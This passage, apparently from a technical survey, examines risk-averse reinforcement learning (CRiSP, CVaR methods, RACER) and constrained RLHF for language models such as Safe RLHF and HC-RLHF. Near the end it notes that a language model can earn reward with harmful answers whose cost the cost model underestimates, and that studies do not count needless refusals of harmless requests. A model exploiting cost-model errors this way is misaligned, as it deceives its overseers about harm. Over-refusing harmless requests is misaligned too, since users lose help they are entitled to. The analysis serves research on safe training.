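- **Line 9** calculates advantages from these net rewards, using the reward critic's prediction minus λ times the cost critic's.
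- **Line 10** sorts the episodes by "full-episode rewards" and calculates their weights.
- **Line 11** makes several clipped updates to the policy with the same batch, and stops early if the new policy has moved too far from the old one.

The clipping differs slightly from PPO's because it applies to the logarithm of an action's probability instead of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Training took 16% longer than with PPO in the constrained experiments.

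Markowitz and colleagues define an episode's full reward as the sum of its rewards r, which they keep separate from cost in the constrained problem. The penalty in lines 8 and 9 changes the utilities and advantages, not r, so line 10 of the published algorithm ranks episodes by reward alone. A program that overwrote r in line 8 before sorting would instead rank them by reward minus penalised cost.

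Ranking episodes by reward instead of net score can change their weights a lot. Suppose that λ is 0.2, that one episode earns a reward of 25 at a cost of 100, and that another earns 10 at no cost. Their net scores are 5 and 10. The first episode might be at the 90th percentile by reward, with a weight of 0.46, but at the 10th by net score, with a weight of 1.67. Ranking by reward alone therefore makes the agent learn less about cost from the dangerous episodes with the highest rewards.

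This does not remove the limit on average cost, because line 3 uses the unweighted average and continues to raise λ while the cost is over budget. But the weighting does not specifically discourage rare, very costly episodes. If the ranking used net scores, costly episodes would tend to gain weight, and the method would mix both kinds of risk aversion. The unconstrained version of the algorithm does mix them, because its reward already includes a fixed penalty for cost, so its results measure something different from the constrained ones.

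The new objective also weakens the theory behind the multiplier, because it can create a duality gap. In the three-speed example with a budget of 5, the best policy at η = 0.5 is still to go fast 37.5% of the time and at medium speed otherwise. Its weighted reward is 5.24, but the lowest bound from the dual problem is still 6.25. At λ = 0.75, always going fast and always going at medium speed both have a net score of 2.5, while the mixture has only 1.5, and no other multiplier makes the mixture the best choice either.

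As with a limit on entropic risk, the best policy may depend on what has already happened in the episode. Lepel and Barakat proved that an optimal policy can depend on only the current state, the time and the running total of reward. CRiSP does not add the running total to the robot's observations.

### Learning only from the worst episodes

An older approach maximises CVaR, here the average return of the worst episodes. For the worst 5%, the weight function has a slope of 20 up to the 5th percentile and 0 above it. The standard estimate of the gradient, which Aviv Tamar and colleagues introduced in 2015, is

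$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\{R_i\le \hat q\}\,(R_i-\hat q)\,S_i,$$

where α is the share of worst episodes and q̂ is the highest return among them. No coefficient is ever positive, so the update only makes the actions in bad episodes less likely.

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) identified two problems with this method. First, it wastes data. With 400 episodes per update and α = 5%, it learns from the 20 worst episodes and discards the other 380.

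They call the second problem *blindness to success*. Early in training, many episodes may fail in the same way and have the same low return. If more than 5% of a batch has this return, q̂ equals it, every R − q̂ among the worst episodes is zero, and the policy stops changing. The agent may succeed in other episodes, but the update doesn't use them.

Larger batches do not help. If a share β of episodes has the lowest return, and β is greater than α, the probability of escaping within n updates is at most

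$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}.$$

For β = 25%, α = 5% and 400 episodes per batch, that is about one in 80 million over a million updates.

Greenberg and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a guarded maze similar to the one used to test ORAC. The agent took the long, safe route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of these were among the worst 5%. In most updates, the agent reached neither the guard nor the goal in any of the worst episodes, and they all returned exactly −32. The agent never learned to prefer the safe route.

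In a driving task, an agent trained on its worst 1% of episodes did worse in that 1% than a risk-neutral agent did in its own worst 1%. Risk-averse training can therefore fail at its own objective because its updates use too little of the agent's experience.

The Wang weighting is less vulnerable because every episode keeps some weight. Even a success at the 90th percentile has about half the influence it would have in risk-neutral training.

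### Repairs

Greenberg and colleagues proposed combining a schedule with a sampler. Under the schedule, the agent first learns from all episodes, then from a gradually smaller share of the worst ones, reaching the target share after 80% of training. With a 5% target and 250 updates, the agent is still learning from the worst 52.5% at update 100. The sampler generates more episodes with dangerous conditions, such as a guard who demands a high payment. In the maze, the schedule alone led to the short route and the sampler alone left the agent blind to success, but together they produced the safe route. The sampler requires some control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere. *CVaR Deep Optimal Stopping* (2026), a newer paper on learning when to stop a process, also changes the share of episodes gradually to avoid blindness to success.

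*Return Capping* (2025) keeps the good episodes but limits their returns. With a cap of 2, returns of −32, 4 and 8 become −32, 2 and 2. The agent can still learn that reaching the goal is better than wandering, but gains nothing from exceeding the cap. The ideal cap is the return at the chosen percentile under the best risk-averse policy, which is unknown before training. Some tasks are also sensitive to the minimum cap the designer sets.

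*Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) addresses a related weakness in methods that add a running total to the state. An earlier version gives the agent no reward until the end of the episode, when it deducts any shortfall from a target. The new method instead rewards the agent at each step for reducing the remaining shortfall. For example, with a target of 10 and no discounting, an agent that would have earned 4, 3 and 5 receives 4, 3 and 3. This gives the same capped total as return capping, but the algorithm solves for a grid of targets in one run, so the designer does not have to guess the cap. The paper provides convergence guarantees for value iteration and Q-learning, which estimate the value of states or actions instead of following a policy gradient. Its versions of both methods divide the running total into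 a grid.

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses the fact that the average of the worst 10% of returns is also the average of all quantiles below 10%. Its objective is a weighted sum of these two expressions, so the best policy is unchanged, but the quantile part can use data from every episode.

A critic predicts the quantiles of future return in each state. Suppose the agent is aiming for a total of 5 and has collected 2. The algorithm finds the quantile level at which the predicted future return is 3 and judges the next action at that level. In the simplest version, an action judged at the 10% level gets a credit of 0.1 if the result matches or exceeds the prediction and −0.9 if it falls short. Successes therefore contribute to the update, but each one counts less than a failure.

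Luo and Delage tested the method on three tasks, with ten runs each and only 20 episodes per update. In a maze with a target of the worst 10%, the standard method had only two episodes to learn from per update, and it failed. Return capping earned high returns but did not find the safe route in every run, while the new method quickly settled on it. The new method was the only one that almost always landed a simulated spacecraft on the safe side of its landing area. Luo and Delage have not proved that the quantile part converges from any starting point, but its weight can shrink to zero during training, which leaves the standard method.

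In the spacecraft task and the third task, balancing a pendulum, the danger was random noise with an average of zero, so the agent could avoid it without giving up any expected reward. These two tasks therefore show that an agent can learn to be cautious, but not how much reward it might have to give up to do so.

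## Whether risk-averse agents earn more reward at the same cost

CRiSP gives more weight to an agent's low-reward episodes and uses a Lagrange multiplier to hold its average cost at a target. Markowitz and colleagues report that these agents earn more reward than risk-neutral agents at the same cost. But no policy can have a higher expected reward than the best risk-neutral policy with the same expected cost, so risk aversion cannot be a better objective for maximizing average reward. Either the risk-neutral agents failed to learn the best policy, or the comparison measured something other than expected reward at equal expected cost, or the difference was due to chance.

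### The constrained comparison

The six tasks were Goal, Button and Push at level 2, each with the Point and Car robots. Markowitz and colleagues trained five agents per method on each task. They set the cost limit at half the cost incurred by an agent trained without a cost constraint, which is a loose limit. On Goal with the Point robot, plain PPO's average cost of 159 in Safety-Gymnasium would give a limit of about 80, more than three times the usual 25.

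Markowitz and colleagues compared CRiSP with three risk-neutral methods: RCPO with PPO's updates, RCPO with TRPO's updates, and FOCOPS. They tried to make these baselines strong, and replaced FOCOPS's multiplier update with a more stable one. They left out CPO because it failed to enforce its cost limits. They also left out the standard versions of PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, because their costs oscillated unless the multiplier changed very slowly or the limit was very low.

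CRiSP earned more reward than all three at the target cost, on all six tasks. The results are training curves without a table of final rewards and costs, so it is hard to say how large the gains were or how closely the costs matched. Small mismatches in cost should not matter much. In separate runs with a fixed penalty, Markowitz and colleagues subtracted between 0.025 and 0.075 points of reward per unsafe step. At those rates, an agent that overshot its target by 10 unsafe steps would gain less than 1 point.

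### A second change in the same algorithm

CRiSP differs from RCPO with PPO both in its weighting and in applying PPO's clipping to the logarithm of an action's probability. Markowitz and Staley (2023), in *Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization*, found that the clipping change alone raised reward.

PPO makes several small updates from each batch of episodes. After the first update the policy has changed, so PPO multiplies each action's gradient by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. The new objective drops this ratio. Suppose a good action has risen from a probability of 10% to 11%, and a bad one has fallen from 10% to 9%. The next step towards the good action is then 9% smaller than PPO's, and the next step away from the bad one is 11% larger. The agent moves away from failures faster than towards successes. Markowitz and Staley call this pessimism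 too, although it doesn't rank episodes and the agent still tries to maximise its average reward.

They put the new objective into RCPO and repeated the constrained experiment on the same six tasks, with the same rule for the cost target and five runs per method. With the Point robot, this version earned more reward than RCPO with PPO or TRPO and reached the target cost about as quickly. With the Car robot, it beat the PPO version but was comparable to the TRPO version.

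Part of CRiSP's lead over RCPO with PPO, perhaps a large part, therefore comes from the clipping. The Car results are indirect evidence that the weighting also helps, because CRiSP beat RCPO with TRPO on all three Car tasks, while the new clipping alone was only "comparable" to it. But "comparable" is a loose description of a set of curves, and the two sets of runs come from different papers.

A test outside Safety Gym suggests the opposite. In the Meta-World MT10 benchmark, one agent must learn ten robot-arm tasks, with 50 variations of each. Markowitz and colleagues found that an unconstrained version of their method, with η = 0.75, did much better there than PPO and about as well as SAC. Markowitz and Staley then found that the new clipping without any weighting also did much better than PPO, and as well as SAC or slightly better. The evidence is rough because each method was run three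 times, but there is no sign that the weighting helped.

The two changes may also depend on each other. Markowitz and colleagues tried the weighting with updates modelled on TRPO and found that this weakened its effect. They suspect the cause is TRPO's approximate gradient and its limit on how far the policy can move.

### Runs that isolate the weighting

A fair test of the weighting needs a risk-neutral agent with the new clipping, trained under the same cost target. In the published version of the CRiSP paper, Markowitz and colleagues say that their clipping consistently did better than PPO's, and they cite a pair of curves in their plots as evidence. They apparently ran this control, but they do not list it among their constrained baselines or give its reward, and their written comparison is with the other three methods.

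The clearest evidence comes from Markowitz and colleagues' unconstrained runs, in which the reward included a fixed penalty for each unsafe step (0.075 on Goal, 0.05 on Button and 0.025 on Push). They trained the same algorithm on four objectives. The first was the ordinary expected reward. Two used the Wang function, with η = 0.5 for pessimism and η = −0.5 for optimism. The last used Tversky and Kahneman's original formula, which gives extra weight to both the best and the worst outcomes and converts rewards into utilities.

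They then ran each trained agent for 1,000 episodes, in which it always took its most likely action. The table shows the average total reward after the penalty, with the spread over five training runs.

| Training objective | Point, Goal | Car, Button | Point, Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 11.0 ± 3.2 | 8.7 ± 1.0 | 3.2 ± 2.1 |
| Expected reward | 15.6 ± 0.3 | 11.5 ± 1.2 | 4.1 ± 0.6 |
| Tversky and Kahneman | 15.2 ± 1.4 | 11.8 ± 1.2 | 3.9 ± 1.5 |
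| Pessimistic | 17.9 ± 0.4 | 16.7 ± 0.5 | 9.3 ± 2.1 |

The risk-neutral agents were trying to maximise average total reward, with no constraint. The pessimistic agents reached 17.9 on Goal, so a policy that earns at least that much exists, but the risk-neutral agents did not find it. They fell short of the attainable total by at least 13% on Goal, 31% on Button and 56% on Push.

Luck is unlikely to explain the gaps, because they are between 2.5 and 6 times the larger of the two spreads. Measurement could have played some part, because testing agents on their most likely actions does not penalise them for being more random in training, which favours the pessimistic agents. However, those agents were also ahead during training, when their actions were random. Discounting could also have contributed, since the weights depend on undiscounted reward and the rest of the update does not. It probably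 matters little here, because these robots earn reward for every bit of progress and seldom wait long for it, so the remaining candidate is a difference in learning.

Markowitz and colleagues also scored every agent on the objectives that the other agents had trained on, with similar results. On Goal, the optimistic agents scored 14.0 on the optimistic objective, compared with 18.5 for the risk-neutral agents and 20.2 for the pessimistic ones. The order was the same on the other two tasks. If each agent had found the best policy for its own objective, each would have come first on its own measure. The shortcut in CRiSP's gradient may explain some of this, because it exaggerates optimism as well as pessimism. But it has no effect when all episodes have equal weight, as they do for risk-neutral agents, so it cannot explain why those agents fell short on their own objective.

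These runs are weaker evidence about reward *at the same cost*, because the total combines reward and penalty, and the pessimistic agents had lower costs. On Goal, 31 fewer unsafe steps per episode would account for the whole gain of 2.3. On Push it would take 208 fewer, so at least some of that gain probably came from task reward. These agents were also partly averse to cost, because the unconstrained algorithm ranks episodes by reward after the penalty.

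With the penalty again fixed, the pessimistic agents earned a higher total reward at a lower cost than ordinary PPO and TRPO in five of the six tasks at η = 0.5. Markowitz and colleagues had to lower η to 0.25 to get the same result in the sixth. Trying a second value like this gives a new method a small advantage over its competitors.

For the constrained problem, the closest thing to an isolated test is a sweep over η on one task, Button with the Point robot. Higher values of η brought the cost down to its target sooner. Reward was similar over a broad range of positive values around 0.5, and Markowitz and colleagues say that this pattern is fairly general. They say the range runs from uniform weighting up to the point where the agent ignores good outcomes too much. This may mean that a little pessimism is enough to get most of the benefit, or that the weighting makes little difference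 to reward on this task once the cost has settled.

### Exploration and weak spots

Markowitz and colleagues offer two explanations for the gains. The first is that pessimistic weighting keeps the agent exploring varied actions for longer, so it is less likely to settle early on a mediocre policy. Their measurements fit this explanation, since agents trained with a higher η kept a wider spread of actions throughout training.

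The baseline FOCOPS kept its policies more random than CRiSP did and ended with a lower multiplier, yet it earned less reward, so randomness alone is not enough to raise reward. Exploration may still have helped CRiSP, because the two methods' update rules differ in form. Randomness is also a poor measure of exploration. A robot whose motors jitter at every step may cover less of a room than one with steadier controls.

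Markowitz and Staley's results are better evidence for the exploration account. Their new clipping, like the weighting, made policies more random than PPO's and raised reward, and the clipping was the only change in that comparison. But the larger steps away from bad actions could have separately caused both the extra randomness and the higher reward.

The second explanation is that a pessimistic agent keeps working on whatever it does worst. Once it learns to handle one difficult layout, episodes with another layout fall to the bottom of the ranking and get the most weight. An optimistic agent gives the most weight to its best episodes, so it becomes very good at a few situations and neglects the rest.

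Markowitz and colleagues did not test this directly, but their scores allow a partial check. If pessimistic agents improve mainly where they were weak, their lead should be largest on a measure that gives more weight to bad episodes. The next table shows the pessimistic agents' lead over the risk-neutral agents on three measures of the same test episodes.

| Task | Stressing good episodes | Plain average | Stressing bad episodes |
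|---|---|---|---|
| Point, Goal | 1.7 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Car, Button | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.8 |
| Point, Push | 5.7 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

The prediction holds on Goal and Button but not on Push, where the relative gain was by far the largest and the lead was greatest in the good episodes. Pushing a box is harder to learn than driving to a spot, and the risk-neutral agents averaged only 4.1, so the pessimistic agents may have learned a skill that the others mostly lacked. Pessimism seems to have helped them avoid getting stuck early in training more than it corrected specific weaknesses.

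### Faster driving with fewer crashes

No other group appears to have published a repeat of the constrained CRiSP comparison. The most relevant later result comes from a different kind of algorithm. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) trained small off-road cars to drive as fast as possible and found that a risk-averse agent crashed less during training and ended up faster.

RACER uses several critics, each of which predicts a whole distribution of future reward. It averages these distributions and chooses actions by the worst part of the result, for example the worst 10%. Suppose four of five critics predict a return of 10 for an action, while the fifth predicts a 50% chance of 10 and a 50% chance of a crash with a return of 0. The combined distribution has a 10% chance of a crash. Its average is still 9, but its worst 10% averages 0, so the agent avoids the action. RACER is therefore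 averse both to risk from random terrain and to uncertainty in its own estimates, which it measures by how much the critics disagree. It starts with a low speed limit and raises it as the critics' predictions for higher speeds become more certain.

On a real one-tenth-scale car, ordinary SAC failed four times during training, twice at more than 2 metres per second, and reached an average speed of 2.92 metres per second. RACER failed twice, never at high speed, and reached an average of 3.32 metres per second. These failure counts are very small, so the simulations are more informative. In simulation, Stachowicz and Levine trained each agent five times for 250,000 steps. The table gives total failures during training and then final speed. The "Cheetah" is a simulated two-legged runner that fails if it does not stay upright.

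| Agent | Flat ground | Bumpy ground | Cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 287, 5.87 | 363, 4.23 | 152, 7.67 |
| SAC with a multiplier on failures | 273, 5.93 | 315, 4.24 | 80, 7.45 |
| WCSAC | 253, 2.33 | 445, 3.85 | 14, 0.03 |
| RACER | 69, 6.81 | 100, 4.59 | 11, 9.61 |
| RACER without its handling of ignorance | 122, 6.10 | 165, 4.60 | 23, 9.49 |
| RACER without the moving speed limit | 108, 6.92 | 152, 4.67 | 26, 9.35 |

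RACER had fewer failures and drove faster than the risk-neutral agents, so they can be compared without matching their costs. The difference in failures is far larger than the variation between runs, but the difference in speed is only one to two times the variation. Removing the speed limit left speed roughly unchanged and increased failures, so the limit mainly makes training safer.

As with CRiSP, the main comparison, here against SAC, changes more than the level of risk aversion. SAC's critics predict only an average, and critics that predict a distribution often learn better even when the agent ignores risk. Stachowicz and Levine provide better evidence with a sweep that varied only the level of risk aversion. An agent that focused on roughly the worst 10% of outcomes was faster than the risk-neutral version of the same algorithm and failed far less often. At the worst 5% and beyond,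 speed fell dramatically. CRiSP shows the same general pattern, with pessimism helping up to a point and then hurting.

Stachowicz and Levine hypothesise that the gain comes from how crashes affect the critic. A critic that minimises squared error is very sensitive to rare, extreme outcomes, so an agent that often crashes gets a worse critic and learns less from its ordinary driving. They did not test this hypothesis separately, but work on a different technique supports the general idea. *Towards Efficient Risk-Sensitive Policy Gradient* (2024) reports that Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig found that a safety filter that kept an agent out of unsafe states during training also improved its performance and reduced the data it needed. This suggests that avoiding accidents helps learning even when the objective is risk-neutral.

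This explanation probably applies less to CRiSP. A crash in RACER's tasks ends the run and all future reward, whereas a Safety Gym robot that drives through a hazard carries on. In the constrained runs, the reward critic is also trained on reward alone, without the cost.

RACER also does not show whether risk-averse agents earn more reward at the same cost. It has no cost budget, and it counts failures during training, not those of the finished policy. A finished policy that drives faster might also crash more often, in which case some of its extra speed would come from accepting more crashes.

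### When caution makes learning worse

Risk aversion does not reliably help learning. In the driving comparison, WCSAC was much slower than SAC on flat ground and barely moved when controlling the Cheetah. Stachowicz and Levine attribute this to its Gaussian critic, which made training unstable. McCarthy and colleagues added optimism to WCSAC because they think risk aversion about cost generally makes agents explore less.

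The two claims about exploration are compatible because the mechanisms differ. A tail constraint makes an agent avoid actions with uncertain costs, including some that would turn out well. CRiSP's weighting acts on the update after the episode ends, and discourages actions that turned out badly more strongly.

Some agents learn better with a *risk-seeking* objective, which gives unusually good results more weight. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) tests one on language models that learn to solve mathematical problems. These models start with strong habits from earlier training, and ordinary reinforcement learning often improves their first attempts without widening the range of problems they can solve in several attempts. The risk-seeking objective led them to new lines of reasoning, and they solved more problems within several attempts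 while doing at least as well on the first.

In Safety Gym, optimistic weighting had the opposite effect and narrowed what the agents did. Whether optimism or pessimism helps probably depends on why the learner is stuck. A language model that solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts needs to learn from the rare success, while a robot that already reaches most of its goals has more to learn from the episodes where it fails. On this view, pessimism is one of several ways to change what an agent learns from, and no single value of η should suit every task.

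Theory has not settled the matter either. *Towards Efficient Risk-Sensitive Policy Gradient* examines whether a risk-sensitive objective can reduce the number of updates that a basic policy gradient needs. Fewer updates would mean faster learning, but not necessarily a better final policy. Most of the experiments described here stop after a fixed number of steps, so a difference in reward could reflect either one.

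Lee and colleagues' method can make reward, cost or both risk-averse, so it would suit a comparison of risk aversion in reward with risk aversion in cost, although it measures risk per step rather than per episode. They claim that it leads to fewer violations of the risk constraint and more stable results, but not that it earns more reward at the same average cost.

### An experiment that would decide the question

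An experiment should first separate the effects of CRiSP's two changes by comparing four versions of the same program, which combine either PPO's clipping or the new clipping with either uniform or pessimistic weights. The versions should otherwise be identical, including the multiplier's learning rate, and should get the same amount of tuning. If the new clipping with uniform weights earns as much reward as full CRiSP, the pessimistic weights did not cause the gain.

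Researchers should train each version under several cost budgets, including tight ones such as 25, to compare each pessimistic agent with the risk-neutral trade-off curve at that agent's measured cost. They should test every agent twice, once with random actions and once without.

Five runs per version are too few to detect a difference between them unless it is large. On Button with the Car robot, the risk-neutral agents in the unconstrained test had a spread of 1.2 points between runs. If both versions vary that much, five runs of each will reliably detect only a difference of about 2.4 points or more. Detecting a difference of 1 point takes about 24 runs of each.

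Variants of the experiment could test these explanations. To test exploration, the risk-neutral agent could get a bonus for random actions, adjusted until its policies are as random as the pessimistic agent's. If its reward catches up, randomness explains the difference. To test attention to weak spots, the same set of weights could be assigned to episodes at random, which would keep the weighting uneven but remove its connection with poor results. Ranking episodes by reward after the cost penalty would also show how much of any gain comes from aversion to cost.

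The ceiling on expected reward implies that a pessimistic agent can earn more on average than a risk-neutral one only if the risk-neutral agent has not finished learning or cannot finish. The most informative test would be to set η to zero in a well-trained pessimistic agent and continue training it under the same budget. If pessimism is only an aid to learning, the agent's average reward should hold steady or rise. The original risk-neutral agents should also train for several times as long. Pessimism saves time if they catch up, but leads to policies that ordinary training does not find if they stay behind. In either case, a designer who wants the highest average reward should use the pessimistic weighting early and switch it off before training ends.

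## Reward and cost limits in training language models

A language model is also a policy. Its state is the user's prompt and the text so far, and each action adds a word or part of one. An episode is usually a single answer, with one reward for helpfulness and one cost for harm. Nobody can write a formula for either, so two other networks learn them from human judgements.

Ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often uses only one *reward model*. People compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. But a refusal can be both the safest answer and the least helpful one, so each annotator has to decide how to weigh safety against helpfulness.

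### Separate judgements of help and harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to treat balancing helpfulness and harmlessness as a constrained problem. Annotators label each answer safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violations. They then rank the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If the prompt asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. Annotators agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall preference. The *BeaverTails* (2023) dataset contains such judgements, and several later projects use it.

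The reward model gives each answer y a score R(y), and the predicted probability that people prefer y to y′ is

$$\sigma\big(R(y)-R(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of winning. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged. That is fine for reward, but a cost budget needs a fixed zero point. Dai and colleagues therefore train the *cost model* on the safety labels as well, by minimising

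$$-\log\sigma\big(C(y_w)-C(y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w C(y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l C(y_l)\big).$$

Here y_w is the more harmful answer of the pair, and s is +1 for an unsafe answer and −1 for a safe one. The last two terms compare each answer with an imaginary one that has a cost of 0, the boundary between safe and unsafe. An answer with a cost of 2 has a predicted 88% chance of being unsafe.

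### Three rounds of Safe RLHF

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of at most 0. This is hard to enforce, so they limited the average cost instead. Their costs can be negative, unlike those in Safety Gym, so very safe answers can offset harmful ones. For example, nine answers with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of 15 have an average cost of −3, which would meet a budget of −3.

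Training uses PPO with an adjustable multiplier, as for robots, but updates the multiplier's logarithm:

$$\ln\lambda \leftarrow \ln\lambda + \alpha\,\lambda\,(\bar C - d),$$

where C̄ is a moving average of recent costs and α is a learning rate. This keeps λ positive and makes it move faster when it is already large. A further penalty, based on KL divergence, discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point, since such drift can make its writing worse.

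Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and went through the whole process three times. Each round used new answers, judgements, reward models and cost models. Before the second and third rounds, researchers tried to provoke harmful answers and added the successful prompts to the training set.

| Round | Budget | Cost model's accuracy on safety labels | Effect on answers |
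|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 95.6% | costs fell clearly |
| 2 | −3 | 84.5% | fewer answers had costs above 0 |
| 3 | −3 | 85.9% | reward rose, and most answers stayed below 0 |

Annotators judged 53.1% of Alpaca's answers harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model's Elo rating was 364 points higher than Alpaca's for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. These leads correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons against Alpaca.

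These gains also reflect the new data collected in each round. To test the multiplier itself, Dai and colleagues trained models with seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100. GPT-4 judged that very high and very low penalties improved one quality at the expense of the other, and that even the moderate penalties of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF. This resembles Spoor and colleagues' result for robots, where an automatic multiplier sometimes beat every fixed one.

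### Simpler training and a safety test

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF takes a lot of compute because it trains a reward model and a cost model as well as the language model. An alternative is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on preference pairs, without a reinforcement-learning stage. *BSO* (2026) describes two ways to add safety to DPO. SACPO trains first for helpfulness and then for safety, while SafeDPO edits the data. If annotators preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, SafeDPO swaps the two so that the safe answer is always the preferred one. This requires no cost model, but it provides no budget for designers to tighten or relax.

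LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), sets the balance between reward and cost while the language model generates text, without changing the model. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the full Safe RLHF procedure to models that take images as well as text.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) adds a final test. Its method, HC-RLHF, sets aside some prompts, measures the trained model's average cost on them, and releases the model only if a statistical upper bound on that average is within budget. For example, with 4,000 prompts and a standard deviation of 10, the 90% bound is 0.2 above the measured average. To make a pass more likely, training also uses a stricter constraint, which requires the average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation to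 stay within budget. This constraint mainly guards against error in the estimated average rather than against rare disasters.

With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Safe RLHF met cost limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. Each method was run only once per limit. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answer more helpful in 55% of cases and Safe RLHF's in 30%. For harmlessness, the figures were 46% and 29%.

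A stricter constraint cannot raise the best attainable reward, so something else must explain HC-RLHF's lead in helpfulness. Safe RLHF may not have reached its optimum, or HC-RLHF may have drifted further from the starting model. A fair comparison therefore has to match the language models on this drift as well as on cost.

A model's average helpfulness can also rise because it answers most questions better, even if it still refuses harmless requests, such as explaining how to kill a computer process. The main comparisons of Safe RLHF and HC-RLHF measure helpfulness with reward models, GPT-4 or human preferences. They do not count refusals of harmless requests separately, so they do not show how many needless refusals accompany each reduction in harmful answers.

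### Fine-tuning on the worst answers

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025; NeurIPS 2024) applied CVaR to RLHF. Its method, RA-RLHF, has no separate cost or budget. It uses Greenberg and colleagues' schedule to narrow training to the answers with the lowest rewards. Because the reward is for positive or non-toxic text, the method is in effect risk-averse about harm.

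One task was to complete film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative openings, GPT-2 had an average sentiment score of −0.44 with RA-RLHF and −1.16 with ordinary RLHF, over three runs each. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, scored −1.11 and −1.51 respectively in a single run. RA-RLHF also produced less toxic text on two other tasks.

Chaudhary and colleagues report that their method, RA-RLHF, did better than ordinary RLHF over all prompts as well as on the worst ones. Ordinary RLHF aims for the highest average, so this resembles the unconstrained CRiSP results. But RA-RLHF also made GPT-2 slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews, which suggests that the model may have drifted further from its starting point than it did under ordinary RLHF. Ordinary RLHF might have reached a higher reward if it had been allowed the same drift.

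A designer may want more caution for medical advice than for fiction. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, trained one model that takes the share of worst answers as an input, using shares from 10% to 90%, and tested it on shares in between. For the worst 20% of answers on a harm-avoidance task, it scored 8.54, nearly matching the 8.58 of a model trained specifically for that share. These figures are for a model with only 70 million parameters, though they report similar findings with up to 8 billion.

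The experiments also allow a rough comparison of strong and weak risk aversion. The table shows scores averaged over the worst 80% of answers, which is close to an ordinary average. Higher scores are better.

| Trained on | Harm avoidance | Film reviews | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 10% | 9.14 | 0.79 | −0.086 |
| Worst 90% | 8.74 | 0.89 | −0.094 |

The models trained on the worst 90% led only on film reviews, although they should have the advantage here. The differences on film reviews and toxicity are smaller than the variation between runs. No task measures helpfulness separately from harm, so a bland or evasive answer could do well on the harm-avoidance task.

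### Limiting the whole distribution of harm

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, keep helpfulness and harm separate. Their method, RAD, sorts the costs of the new model's answers and of the starting model's, and compares them rank by rank. If Q(u) is the cost at rank u, the constraint is

$$\int_0^1 w(u)\,\max\big(0,\ Q_{\text{start}}(u)-Q_{\text{new}}(u)\big)\,du \ \ge\ \kappa.$$

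The weights w(u) can emphasise the most harmful answers, as in a spectral risk measure, but the formula counts only reductions in cost. For example, with equal weights and κ = 10, lowering the cost of the safer half of answers by 20 is enough, even if the other half become more harmful. Chittepu and colleagues guarantee the full reduction in risk only if costs do not rise at any rank.

The experiments with RAD used a 3-billion-parameter model, trained three times with each of seven sets of weights, and compared it with Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF had to lower the average cost by about 10, and so did RAD when its weights were equal. The cost model classified answers as safe or unsafe.

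| Method | Safe answers | Cut in average cost (Safe RLHF = 100) | Helpfulness against Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | 100 | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 106 | similar |
| RAD, value at risk | 88% | 53 | lower |
| RAD, CVaR | 97% | 92 | lower |
| RAD, linear | 94% | 95 | lower |
| RAD, Wang | 96% | 104 | similar |
| RAD, power | 96% | 98 | similar |
| RAD, exponential | 96% | 107 | similar |

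None of these studies was designed to compare helpfulness at equal harm, but the last three rows nearly allow that comparison. Their average costs are near Safe RLHF's and their helpfulness is similar, so risk aversion about cost brought no clear gain in helpfulness. It may have reduced the number of unsafe answers. The CVaR version had the most safe answers, but it was less helpful than Safe RLHF and had a higher average cost.

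### When the cost model is wrong

The budget applies to the predicted cost, and

$$\text{average harm} = \text{average predicted cost} + \text{average prediction error}.$$

Training controls only the cost that the cost model predicts. It can also widen the gap between predicted cost and actual harm, because an answer whose harm is underestimated can earn reward while appearing to stay within the cost limit. The cost models in the last two rounds of Safe RLHF misclassified about one answer in seven.

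*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) shows that alarming words cause some cost model errors. In one example, a user asks for help breaking into government databases, and the answer refuses, calling the idea dangerous and unethical. Safe RLHF's cost model scored this refusal as unsafe. Such errors can discourage good refusals, while a harmful answer in mild language may pass. The examples show faulty scores, but they do not show a trained model that met its cost limit and still did harm.

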